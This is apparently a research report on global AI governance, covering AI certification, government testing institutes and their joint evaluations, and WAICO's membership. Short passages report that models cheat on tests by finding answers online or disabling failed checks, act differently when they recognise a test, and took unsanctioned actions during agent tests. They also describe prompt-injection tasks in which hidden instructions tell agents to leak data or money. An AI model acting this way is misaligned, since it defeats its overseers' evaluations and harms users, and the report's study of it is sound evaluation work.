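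The certificate published by Auditdata (2026), a software company in Copenhagen, shows how limited a claim of certification is. The auditors visited on 2 April 2026, the certifier approved the certificate a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due within a year. The certificate covers the company's use of AI in supporting software development, in consulting and in internal processes. It "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services", so the company may not present its software as certified.

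Suppose a certified company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and the program gives women lower scores. The auditor can check that the company looked for this risk, recorded what it found, made someone responsible and followed its own plan. But the auditor does not have to test the program on sample applications, and the standard does not set a limit on the gap between men's and women's scores. A company that measured the gap, judged it acceptable and documented its reasons could keep its certificate.

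Galdon Clavell and Magaard call certification a low bar for this reason. It still has some value, because a company can hardly fix its AI systems without a list of them, and customers learn that someone outside the company has reviewed it. As with pledges, though, the best-organized companies are likely to seek certification first, which would make the standard look more effective than it is.

### The network of government testers

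AI safety institutes examine the models themselves. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to connect them, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Before that meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the members to work towards consensus on safety practices, particularly companies' safety frameworks. The network chose the narrower task of agreeing on how to run tests.

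In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities. The new name drops the word "safety", which the UK and the US had already removed from the names of their own institutes.

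The US seems to have gained influence over the network's methods while doing less of the shared testing. It led the first joint test in 2024 with the UK and Singapore, but took no part in the third, in July 2025. It then hosted the network's December meeting in San Diego. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, states that American participation should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also notes that the network's emerging consensus reflects much of the American institute's own work.

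### The guidance of July 2026

The network completed its first formal guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test language models for governments and businesses, and it repeatedly refers them to a NIST draft for details. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Much of the advice is about how careful testers can still get inaccurate results.

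Testers usually adjust their instructions to a model to bring out its full ability. One problem is that if they do this on the same questions they later report, the score will be too high. The network therefore recommends using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. On a small test, this split makes the final result imprecise. With 100 questions, about 25 are left for the final result, and a score of 80% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The network acknowledges that the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages.

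Models can also cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check that they have failed. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Testers can report the cases in which its output mentions the test, but measuring how often a model recognizes a test without mentioning it remains an open problem. The network also advises testers to compare a sample of the automated grades with human grades.

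The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks. It does not cover AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and it does not explain how to interpret results. Omitting agents was especially awkward that July because, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's institute and two developers each reported that month that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, with the institute recording 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces that the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

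### Two joint tests

The members have published three joint testing exercises, and reports on the second and third show how far they are from a common measurement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 test of chatbot safeguards. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 test of AI agents. Singapore led the February test and the part of the July test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

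| | Chatbot test | Agent test (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both of which anyone can download | A larger closed model and a smaller downloadable one, both unnamed |
| Material | 699 prompts in the full set | 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Average share of acceptable results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
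| Disagreement between people and the grading model | Up to 18.9%, depending on the language | 15–36% for one grading model, 23–41% for the other |

In the chatbot test, institutes translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third language model graded every answer, and then people who knew the language graded it again. Safeguards in other languages were usually somewhat weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of those prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English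 than in the best of the other languages.

The human graders and the grading model disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), usually because the answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The grading model accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought it helped someone violate the man's privacy.

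Some disagreements arose because the same prompt can test different things in different countries, not because of the models. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt rested on the assumption that copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* would breach copyright, but the copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped would fail the test as written, even though the copying was legal in Canada.

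The agent test produced much lower pass rates, 46% and 23%, but the failures include incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. In a third group, an agent could cause harm through carelessness, such as by posting a message that contained a password. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, or in some cases if it could not operate the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed in execution. A more capable agent could therefore score higher without being more cautious.

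Grading was harder too. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some grading models marked it as a pass. People also disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send someone's medical details to a doctor without removing the name. The grading models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were generally more lenient than people, but both models were stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would fix the scores.

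Both teams present their numbers as indicative. Most results came from a single run, few people graded each language, and a difference of two percentage points in the agent test is about three tasks. The members said in advance that they cared more about the method than the scores. The exercises were useful as tests of method because they exposed problems that a single institute working in English would have missed. The later guidance adopts one of the main lessons, to check automated grades against human ones.

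### Who runs the tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified what each member did in all three exercises. They distinguished authority over a test's design from control of the resources needed to run it, such as computing power and access to models. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

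Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In the chatbot test, its staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the agent test, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained a say over content but not the means to repeat the evaluation on its own.

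Wealth may not explain which countries ran models, because Canada did not run any either. The documents do not show whether either country wanted to. In the agent test, the grading models did worst in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya did not control the grading, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the method.

### Testing without the power to act

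Even a good test may change nothing if the tester has no power over the developer. Schwab and colleagues looked for such power in the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, required the company that built the model to test it. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allowed or required organizations to assess themselves.

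Eleven of the jurisdictions have a safety institute or similar evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can take enforcement action based on its findings. It can demand information from developers and fine them, although even the EU does not require developers to let outsiders test their models. The UK's institute has one of the world's most extensive testing programmes, but it has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit. If it found that a model could help someone design a pathogen, it could warn the company and ministers but could not stop the release.

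This conclusion is limited because the study records what texts state, not how officials and companies behave, and takes some of its definitions from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so an institute without formal powers may still have influence. With voluntary access, a company may also show more to a technical partner than it would to an inspector who can fine it. But findings matter most when they are inconvenient to the company, and it can then withdraw its cooperation.

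Many of these governments also have little to enforce. The provisions list 16 kinds of check, including safety testing, audits and certification, but most do not specify what counts as failing. A regulator could not fine a company for failing a test that has no pass mark, and setting a pass mark requires the kind of agreement on measurement that the network is trying to reach.

### Systems already in use

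Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for the Eticas Foundation, an algorithm auditor, argue that the institutes have the wrong focus. They say the institutes were designed to study frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems after release or to measure the effects on the people those systems score. Rich countries have other regulators and auditors for that, but much of the rest of the world does not. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

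Problems with government AI systems can go unnoticed. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk. The system scored 3.9 million children on 280 variables, and Eticas found that in practice it detected poverty. The government received the report in March 2020, and nobody has published it. In Buenos Aires, a court case revealed that officials had used a facial recognition system meant for fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

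Parts of the criticism go too far. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the *International AI Safety Report* as the network's first report, but the Bletchley summit commissioned it before the network existed. The joint tests also went beyond catastrophic risks to cover fraud, privacy and several languages that developers neglect. Eticas would also benefit from more demand for audits. The central point still holds, because both exercises tested models in a laboratory and neither examined a system that a ministry or bank was using.

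The network argues that it should start with measurement because governments and businesses everywhere need evaluators they can trust, and results produced by different methods can't be compared. UK AISI says agreement among the institutes can strengthen the whole field, including outside auditors. Members also accept that they have to move from testing models to testing complete systems. Singapore's institute has published advice on doing this with realistic test environments and data, and France's has published advice for evaluators with few resources.

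This is a good argument in the case of chatbots. A health ministry that wants to offer one in Kiswahili would benefit from knowing that automated grading is unreliable in that language. The argument is much weaker for the child-welfare system, which was a statistical model trained on government records. Eticas needed those records and the government's permission to audit it, and better methods for testing language models would not have provided either.

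Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the shortage of audits comes mainly from a lack of money and demand, and that auditors would appear if someone paid for them. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, allocates less than half of one percent of its budget of about $4.25 billion to oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and philanthropic funders to require an independent audit as a condition of grants and loans. That would give auditors access to systems already in use, and a bank could start with its next loan without waiting for the network to agree on a method.

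## Comparative maps: who belongs to which institution

Researchers have compared many AI institutions to find out which countries are missing and whether the institutions form rival camps. Kenya, for example, belongs to the network of government testers, but India does not. The researchers choose a set of institutions, record features of each one, such as who may join or what its founding text emphasizes, and look for patterns. The membership facts are mostly reliable, but the patterns depend heavily on which institutions the researchers chose and how they scored them.

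### From four boxes to a hundred institutions

Schmitt (2022), in *Mapping global AI governance*, sorted actors and initiatives into a two-by-two table by the kind of actor driving each initiative and whether it worked inside or outside the existing system of international governance. Schmitt found that international organizations were very active and tended to deal with AI within their existing frameworks. Schmitt also saw the first signs of consolidation around the OECD, because of its expertise and its influence on norms.

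Later events support part of this. The OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and the EU and the Council of Europe adopted definitions of AI that match the OECD's almost word for word. But governments have since created a summit series, a UN panel, a network of testing institutes and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the OECD is not at the centre of any of them.

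Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, summarize the findings as showing that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly divided by function. Many bodies therefore do much the same job, as critics of overlapping institutions would expect, but this does not show that the duplication is wasteful. In a later chapter, *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) compares these institutions with those governing other cross-border problems.

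The best-known map is in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body. It counts how many UN member states took part in seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and declarations from GPAI, the G7, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Of the 193 member states, seven took part in all of these and 118 in none, leaving 68 that took part in some.

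The figure of seven results from the choice of sample, because one initiative was the G7's own and only the seven G7 countries could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none is more informative, but it also depends on what the advisory body included. The body left out UN texts because it wanted to know who was missing elsewhere. If it had included UNESCO's recommendation, which 193 states adopted, the figure would have fallen almost to zero. The 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were therefore absent from the sampled initiatives, but nearly all of them had taken part in international AI governance through UNESCO.

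Being outside a club does a government little direct harm. A country that had no part in the G7's code of conduct has no duties under it, but its people use products from the companies the code addresses, and its government had no say in what the G7 asked of those companies. China has made complaints about this exclusion central to its diplomacy. In November 2026, China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报) argued in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* that developing countries are severely under-represented in AI governance, and presented WAICO as a response.

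### Fifteen instruments on two axes

Guey and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, have made the most detailed attempt to place WAICO among the other institutions. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before states signed WAICO's founding agreement. They chose 15 instruments and institutions to represent the main blocs and asked who may join each one and what it is for.

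For the first question, they describe four entry rules. A body is "values-gated" if members must share certain values, "capability-gated" if they need a certain level of development or capacity, "regional" if they must belong to a region, and "universal-open" if any state may join. Their table also uses a fifth label, "club", which the description of the method does not define. They score breadth of membership separately, from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal).

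For the second question, they scored how much each text emphasizes several families of principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of these scores go into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive total places a text on the sovereignty and development side, and a negative one places it on the rights and safety side.

| Instrument or institution | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth |
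|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Universal-open | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Universal-open | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| African Union's Continental AI Strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Universal-open | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Universal-open | 0.0 | 1.00 |
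| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| GPAI | Values-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| OECD Principles | Capability-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values-gated | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values-gated | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values-gated | −1.5 | 0.40 |
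| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an orientation towards sovereignty and development. The 2023 initiative is a statement, so WAICO would be the only organization to combine them.

### Changing one score by half a point

The EU AI Act's score of −2.0 is the lowest possible, so it must have scored 0 for sovereignty, development and openness, and 1 each for rights and safety, which gives (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2. Several combinations could give WAICO its +2.0. For example, scores of 1 each for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and 0 for rights, give (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2. Some credit for safety seems fair because "safety and controllability" is one of the principles in the action plan that China published with its proposal.

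If a second coder disagreed by half a point on a single score, WAICO could drop to +1.5 and the EU AI Act could rise to −1.5. Each would stay on its current side of the map, so the contrast between them holds. The claim about the empty corner is more fragile. UNESCO's recommendation has universal membership and a score of +1.0. Half a point more for sovereignty, or half a point less for safety, would raise it to +1.5, the same score as China's 2023 initiative, and put an organization with nearly 200 members in that corner.

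The formula also favours positive results, because it adds three scores and subtracts only two. It can range from −2 to +3, with a midpoint of +0.5. A text that gave full emphasis to all five subjects would score +1.0 and wrongly appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1.0.

None of this would matter much if several people had scored the texts independently and agreed. Guey and colleagues did not test whether coders agree, and they describe a formal test as a natural next step. If a second coder differed on one judgement in ten, at least one of the five scores would change for about 41% of the instruments, or six of the 15. The team has published its dataset, so others can run the test.

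Another difficulty is that the team took WAICO's values from a founding statement but those of several other bodies from negotiated legal texts. Statements tend to be broader and friendlier in tone than treaties. To limit this problem, the team coded each body's statement of its own purpose.

Breadth is closer to a measure of who could join in principle than of how many countries belong. The Bletchley declaration, endorsed by 28 countries and the EU, scores 0.60, while the African Union's strategy, which covers 55 member states, scores 0.33. WAICO received the maximum score when it had no members, and its 38 founding members are fewer than the 46 countries in GPAI, which scores 0.50.

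Guey and colleagues anticipate the objection that they left out universal bodies with a development mission, such as the UN's telecommunications agency. They reply that such agencies have technical or functional mandates, and that nobody else has proposed a general AI organization that has universal membership, applies no test of values and makes development its main purpose. This narrower claim is reasonable. UNESCO's text rests on human rights in a way that China's proposals do not. This difference is clear from the texts themselves, and the index adds little to it.

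### From a Chinese proposal to a founding agreement

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, together with a 13-point plan. The plan, which Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, calls AI "an international public good". That autumn, Xi promoted the organization at the APEC summit, which President Trump had left early. Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025) notes that the US had rejected efforts to regulate AI internationally.

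No country had formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Many other countries had representatives in the city but did not sign. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to the conference that opened the next day. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China counted 38 founding members.

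The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works towards AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Two reporters for the Chinese state news agency, 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, list its priorities:

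- Capacity-building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy, so that developing countries share in the benefits.
- Matching countries that have AI technology with countries that need it, and encouraging joint work on open-source software.
- Support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact.

According to the same article, membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. WAICO is therefore unlikely to become a regulator, at least at first, but it may do some work on more technical rules. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards and making systems interoperable among WAICO's main functions. If WAICO seriously pursues this work, it will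 overlap with ISO, IEC and ITU, where China already takes part.

Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional structure, the lowest score in their set, and said that nobody had settled who would pay or who would decide. The agreement now gives decision-making power to a Council. On paper, WAICO would earn four points, for a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a defined membership, as many as the OECD's principles received. The fifth point is for a budget, and neither the ministry's account of the signing nor the article on priorities mentions contributions. China, as founder and host, seems the most likely source of early funding, and an organization that depends on one donor tends to do what that donor wants.

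The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (18 November 2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification. If it does here, the agreement needs only one more country to take effect.

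The order of ratification matters because decisions need only a two-thirds majority. In an organization of three, China and Russia could outvote the third member on everything, including early decisions about staff and procedure that later members would inherit.

### Three predictions and the founding members

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO so that others could check their interpretation. News reports and official notices name at least 22 of the 38 founders. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) breaks down the original 29 by region: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries, which adds up to 29 if China is counted separately.

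| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members will mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies | 16 of the 22 named founders took part in none of the UN advisory body's seven initiatives | Correct, though the tendency is modest |
| WAICO will set no political or values-based condition for membership | Official accounts mention none, but existing members decide whom to admit | Apparently correct |
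| Few members will also belong to GPAI | Brazil and Serbia belong to both | Apparently correct |

Of WAICO's 22 named founders, 16 took part in none of the seven initiatives. That is not far above the 13 or so expected in a random draw of 22 countries, since 118 of 193 countries took part in none. The true share among all founders is probably somewhat higher, because reporters tend to name prominent countries first. The absence of rich democracies is more striking. The only European countries at the July signing were Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

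A random set of 22 countries would include about five GPAI members, and WAICO's named founders include two, Brazil and Serbia. *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, also lists both as founders, so this overlap does not rest on a single report. The ten African founders can add at most one more, because Senegal is GPAI's only African member. The prediction of "little overlap" gave no number, so almost any result short of a large overlap would have counted as a success.

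Correct predictions may not support this interpretation over others. China had already said that WAICO would be open to all and would focus on the global South, so the first two predictions rested mostly on the assumption that it would keep its word. Someone who thought that countries join because of loans, trade or diplomatic pressure would have predicted the same members. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether countries with weak economic ties to China also joined, or ask officials whether the lack of a values test played any part in their decision to join.

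### How open is an open door?

Guey and colleagues contrast WAICO with bodies whose members must share certain values. The language used by such bodies supports this contrast. For example, the preamble of the Council of Europe's convention refers to extending cooperation to other states that "share the same values", and GPAI's founders committed themselves to human rights and shared democratic values.

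The two kinds of body are more alike in procedure. Once the Council of Europe's convention is in force, a state that did not help negotiate it can join only by invitation, and the existing parties must agree unanimously. WAICO's members also decide on new applicants. Such votes can keep a government out for political reasons without any written test. No reports have emerged of WAICO refusing anyone, so its openness has not been tested in a difficult case.

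Any state may join WAICO, but limiting membership to sovereign states is a political condition that can exclude major participants in AI. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no realistic prospect of joining an organization based in Shanghai. WAICO is no more restrictive than the UN in this respect, since Taiwan is not a UN member either.

### Where the African, ASEAN and BRICS texts fit

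The regional texts are a good test of whether countries join bodies whose priorities match their own. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. The statement's orientation score is +2.0, the same as WAICO's, and the African Union's 2024 strategy scores +1.5. Both texts received the highest rating for their emphasis on closing the gap in AI capacity between countries. Guey and colleagues place them below WAICO on the map only because BRICS and the African Union have narrower memberships.

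So far, most African governments that adopted an agenda very similar to the one China promotes through WAICO have not signed up to it, which suggests that shared priorities do not explain membership. At least 13 of the African Union's 55 members (24%) have signed, barely above the worldwide rate of 20% (38 of 193 countries). The comparison is rough, because governments may be waiting, and a ministry with a small staff may not treat another organization as urgent. At least five BRICS members have signed: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia.

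The AI governance guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has a neutral score of 0.0 and gives development only medium emphasis. Among ASEAN's members, Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore belongs to GPAI and has led joint tests in the network of AI safety institutes. The guide's neutral score may therefore hide differences among members, since a text that eleven governments can all accept has to avoid the subjects on which they disagree.

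None of the eight Western-led instruments in the study received the top rating for emphasis on development, whereas six of the other seven did. This is the most general finding about development and the least sensitive to small changes in the scores, and a single coder's error could not reverse it. WAICO is therefore addressing a subject that the best-organized Western bodies had treated as secondary, whatever its founders' motives.

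### Are there two rival centres?

Guey and colleagues read their map as showing a second centre of AI governance forming around sovereignty and development. They draw on the idea of competitive regime creation, in which governments dissatisfied with existing institutions build a new one to contest the rules. Wyckoff also writes of a widening divide between the US and China. Plenty of diplomatic evidence supports this view. The US opposed the UN's Scientific Panel while China voted for it, and no G7 country has joined WAICO.

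The orientation scores run from −2.0 to +2.0 in half-point steps and do not form two clusters. The only larger gap, between 0 and +1.0, separates the UN's Dialogue and Panel from UNESCO. Since all three are part of the UN, few people would see that gap as the divide between two global rivals.

Membership does not divide neatly either, as these examples show:

| Country | Western-led body or text | Body or text led by China or the global South |
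|---|---|---|
| Brazil | GPAI | BRICS statement, WAICO |
| Serbia | GPAI | WAICO |
| Georgia | Council of Europe convention (signed) | WAICO (signed) |
| India | GPAI | BRICS statement |
| Kenya | Network of AI safety institutes | African Union strategy |
| China | Bletchley declaration | BRICS statement, WAICO |

Georgia is the clearest case because it signed two binding agreements that are supposed to represent opposite ends of the field. Neither agreement prevents a country from signing both, since WAICO's sets no rules for AI systems that could conflict with the convention's.

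Overlapping membership is weaker evidence against rivalry than it might seem, because when two powerful countries compete, smaller ones often have good reason to join both sides, collect the benefits and avoid offending anyone. Brazil's presence in both GPAI and WAICO fits that explanation as well as it fits the idea that the bodies are complementary. The overlap does show that other countries have not had to choose. If Washington or Beijing began to make access to chips or models conditional on leaving the other's institutions, those countries' reactions would be far more informative than their current memberships, which require them to give up nothing.

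The idea of a Western centre also has problems. At the summit France hosted in Paris, China endorsed the statement, while the US and the UK refused to sign it. European and Asian allies of the US voted for the UN Panel, which the US opposed. The EU has ratified the Council of Europe's convention, and the US has not. These governments share the OECD's principles and the network of testers, among other things, but the US currently disagrees with most of its allies about how far international institutions should go. Some of that disagreement could disappear with a change of government.

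China has endorsed texts that its rivals started, such as the Bletchley declaration and the G20's version of the OECD principles, whereas the G7 countries have stayed out of WAICO. China can therefore present itself as willing to work with everyone. This requires little of China as long as the texts are voluntary, and it did not endorse the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit, in which governments undertook to develop shared thresholds for severe risks.

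Guey and colleagues consider two other roles for WAICO besides rival. It could complement the UN, or it could be a place where developing countries coordinate their positions before they go to larger forums. They think coordination fits the evidence best and describe WAICO as "a caucus with an address". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. That suggests the UN is not hostile to WAICO, although a secretary-general would rarely criticize a permanent member of the Security Council at its own ceremony.

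The weakness of the caucus interpretation is that developing countries already have a caucus at the UN, the Group of 77 and China, which has far more members than WAICO and a record of negotiating on AI. WAICO would have to offer something more, most obviously money, training and access to Chinese technology. If it mainly offers these, it will look more like a development agency with a large industrial sponsor than a caucus. Its second priority, matching suppliers with countries that need technology, suggests this role and could be useful to both sides.

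The evidence so far fits a rivalry between two sponsors, the US and China, better than a world divided into two camps. The two disagree about which institutions should exist, while most other governments join whichever ones seem useful or join none. Several AI institutions, including the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, also have goals that neither Washington nor Beijing set.

### What a list of members leaves out

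A membership map shows who has joined an institution but not whether anything changed afterwards. A government that sends a team to every meeting looks the same on it as one that signs and never returns. Such a map shows 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's convention, but only the EU is ready to be bound by it. Kenya appears as a full member of the testing network, but there is no record of its institute running a model in the joint exercises.

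A map that marks every member country the same way also hides differences in power. Because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the US, an institution could have 150 members and still have no influence over the companies that run the largest clusters, while an agreement among three governments might affect most of them. A map weighted by computing power or by the location of developers would look very different from one that counts countries. The weighted map is better for judging leverage, and the country count is better for judging representation.

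Selection makes it hard to judge the effect of organizations, as it does with pledges, because members differ from non-members before they join. If Laos trains more officials to oversee AI than a similar country outside WAICO, membership might explain the difference, but Laos was already a close partner of China and might have received the same training through a bilateral programme.

Slow ratification could help with this problem. All 38 founders were willing to sign, but some will become full members years before others, occasionally for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an election or a crowded parliamentary calendar. If WAICO reserves its training for full members, researchers could compare early ratifiers with late ones instead of comparing joiners with countries that never wanted to join. They would still need to check why each country was late, since the keenest governments may also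 ratify first.

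## Theory and historical comparison: which designs might work

Nobody has founded an international inspectorate for frontier AI, so researchers have no signatures, meetings or test results to study, as they do for existing institutions. People who argue about such a body have to rely on theory and on the history of other fields. The argument became much more practical in the autumn of 2026, when several heads of government began to call for stronger institutions.

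### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other agreements to address that question. They define centralization as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralized under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

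Their first argument for a central body is its political power. Environmental negotiators avoid writing trade measures into their treaties because they fear a clash with WTO rules. Environmental bodies have no such authority over one another, and their policies have sometimes conflicted. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments corrected this only after almost 30 years. The WTO example shows that a central body can be powerful, but discouraging trade measures in environmental treaties is not necessarily beneficial.

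Countries also need less money and fewer staff to take part in a central body. Separate institutions each need a secretariat and their own experts, and they meet in different cities. A ministry with two AI specialists can't send them to the UN, the OECD, a summit and a standards committee in the same month, so rich countries have more influence when there are many forums.

Slowness is an argument against centralization. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, whereas the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. Cihon and his co-authors add that talks on new technologies tend to be slow when a few states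 have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

Events since 2020 suggest that binding duties delay international AI governance more than centralization does. The Council of Europe's convention imposes duties but isn't meant to govern everything, and it is still not in force seven years after work began. WAICO is open to every state, and it went from proposal to signature in a year because it sets no rules for AI systems. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a central body with weak powers could be set up quickly.

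A central institution can also be brittle. If it fails, no other body is ready to take over, and the failure may discredit later and better proposals. The WTO's appeals court, for example, has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the US has blocked the appointment of judges. Lobbyists also have an easier time when they need to win over only one organization, but Cihon and colleagues point out that when there are many, the strongest players are the ones who can afford to lobby them all.

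The hardest trade-off is between breadth (how many states join) and depth (how much they must do). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the US could join without a Senate vote, but the US later withdrew. A central AI body would probably have to choose between strict rules for a few members and weak rules for nearly everyone.

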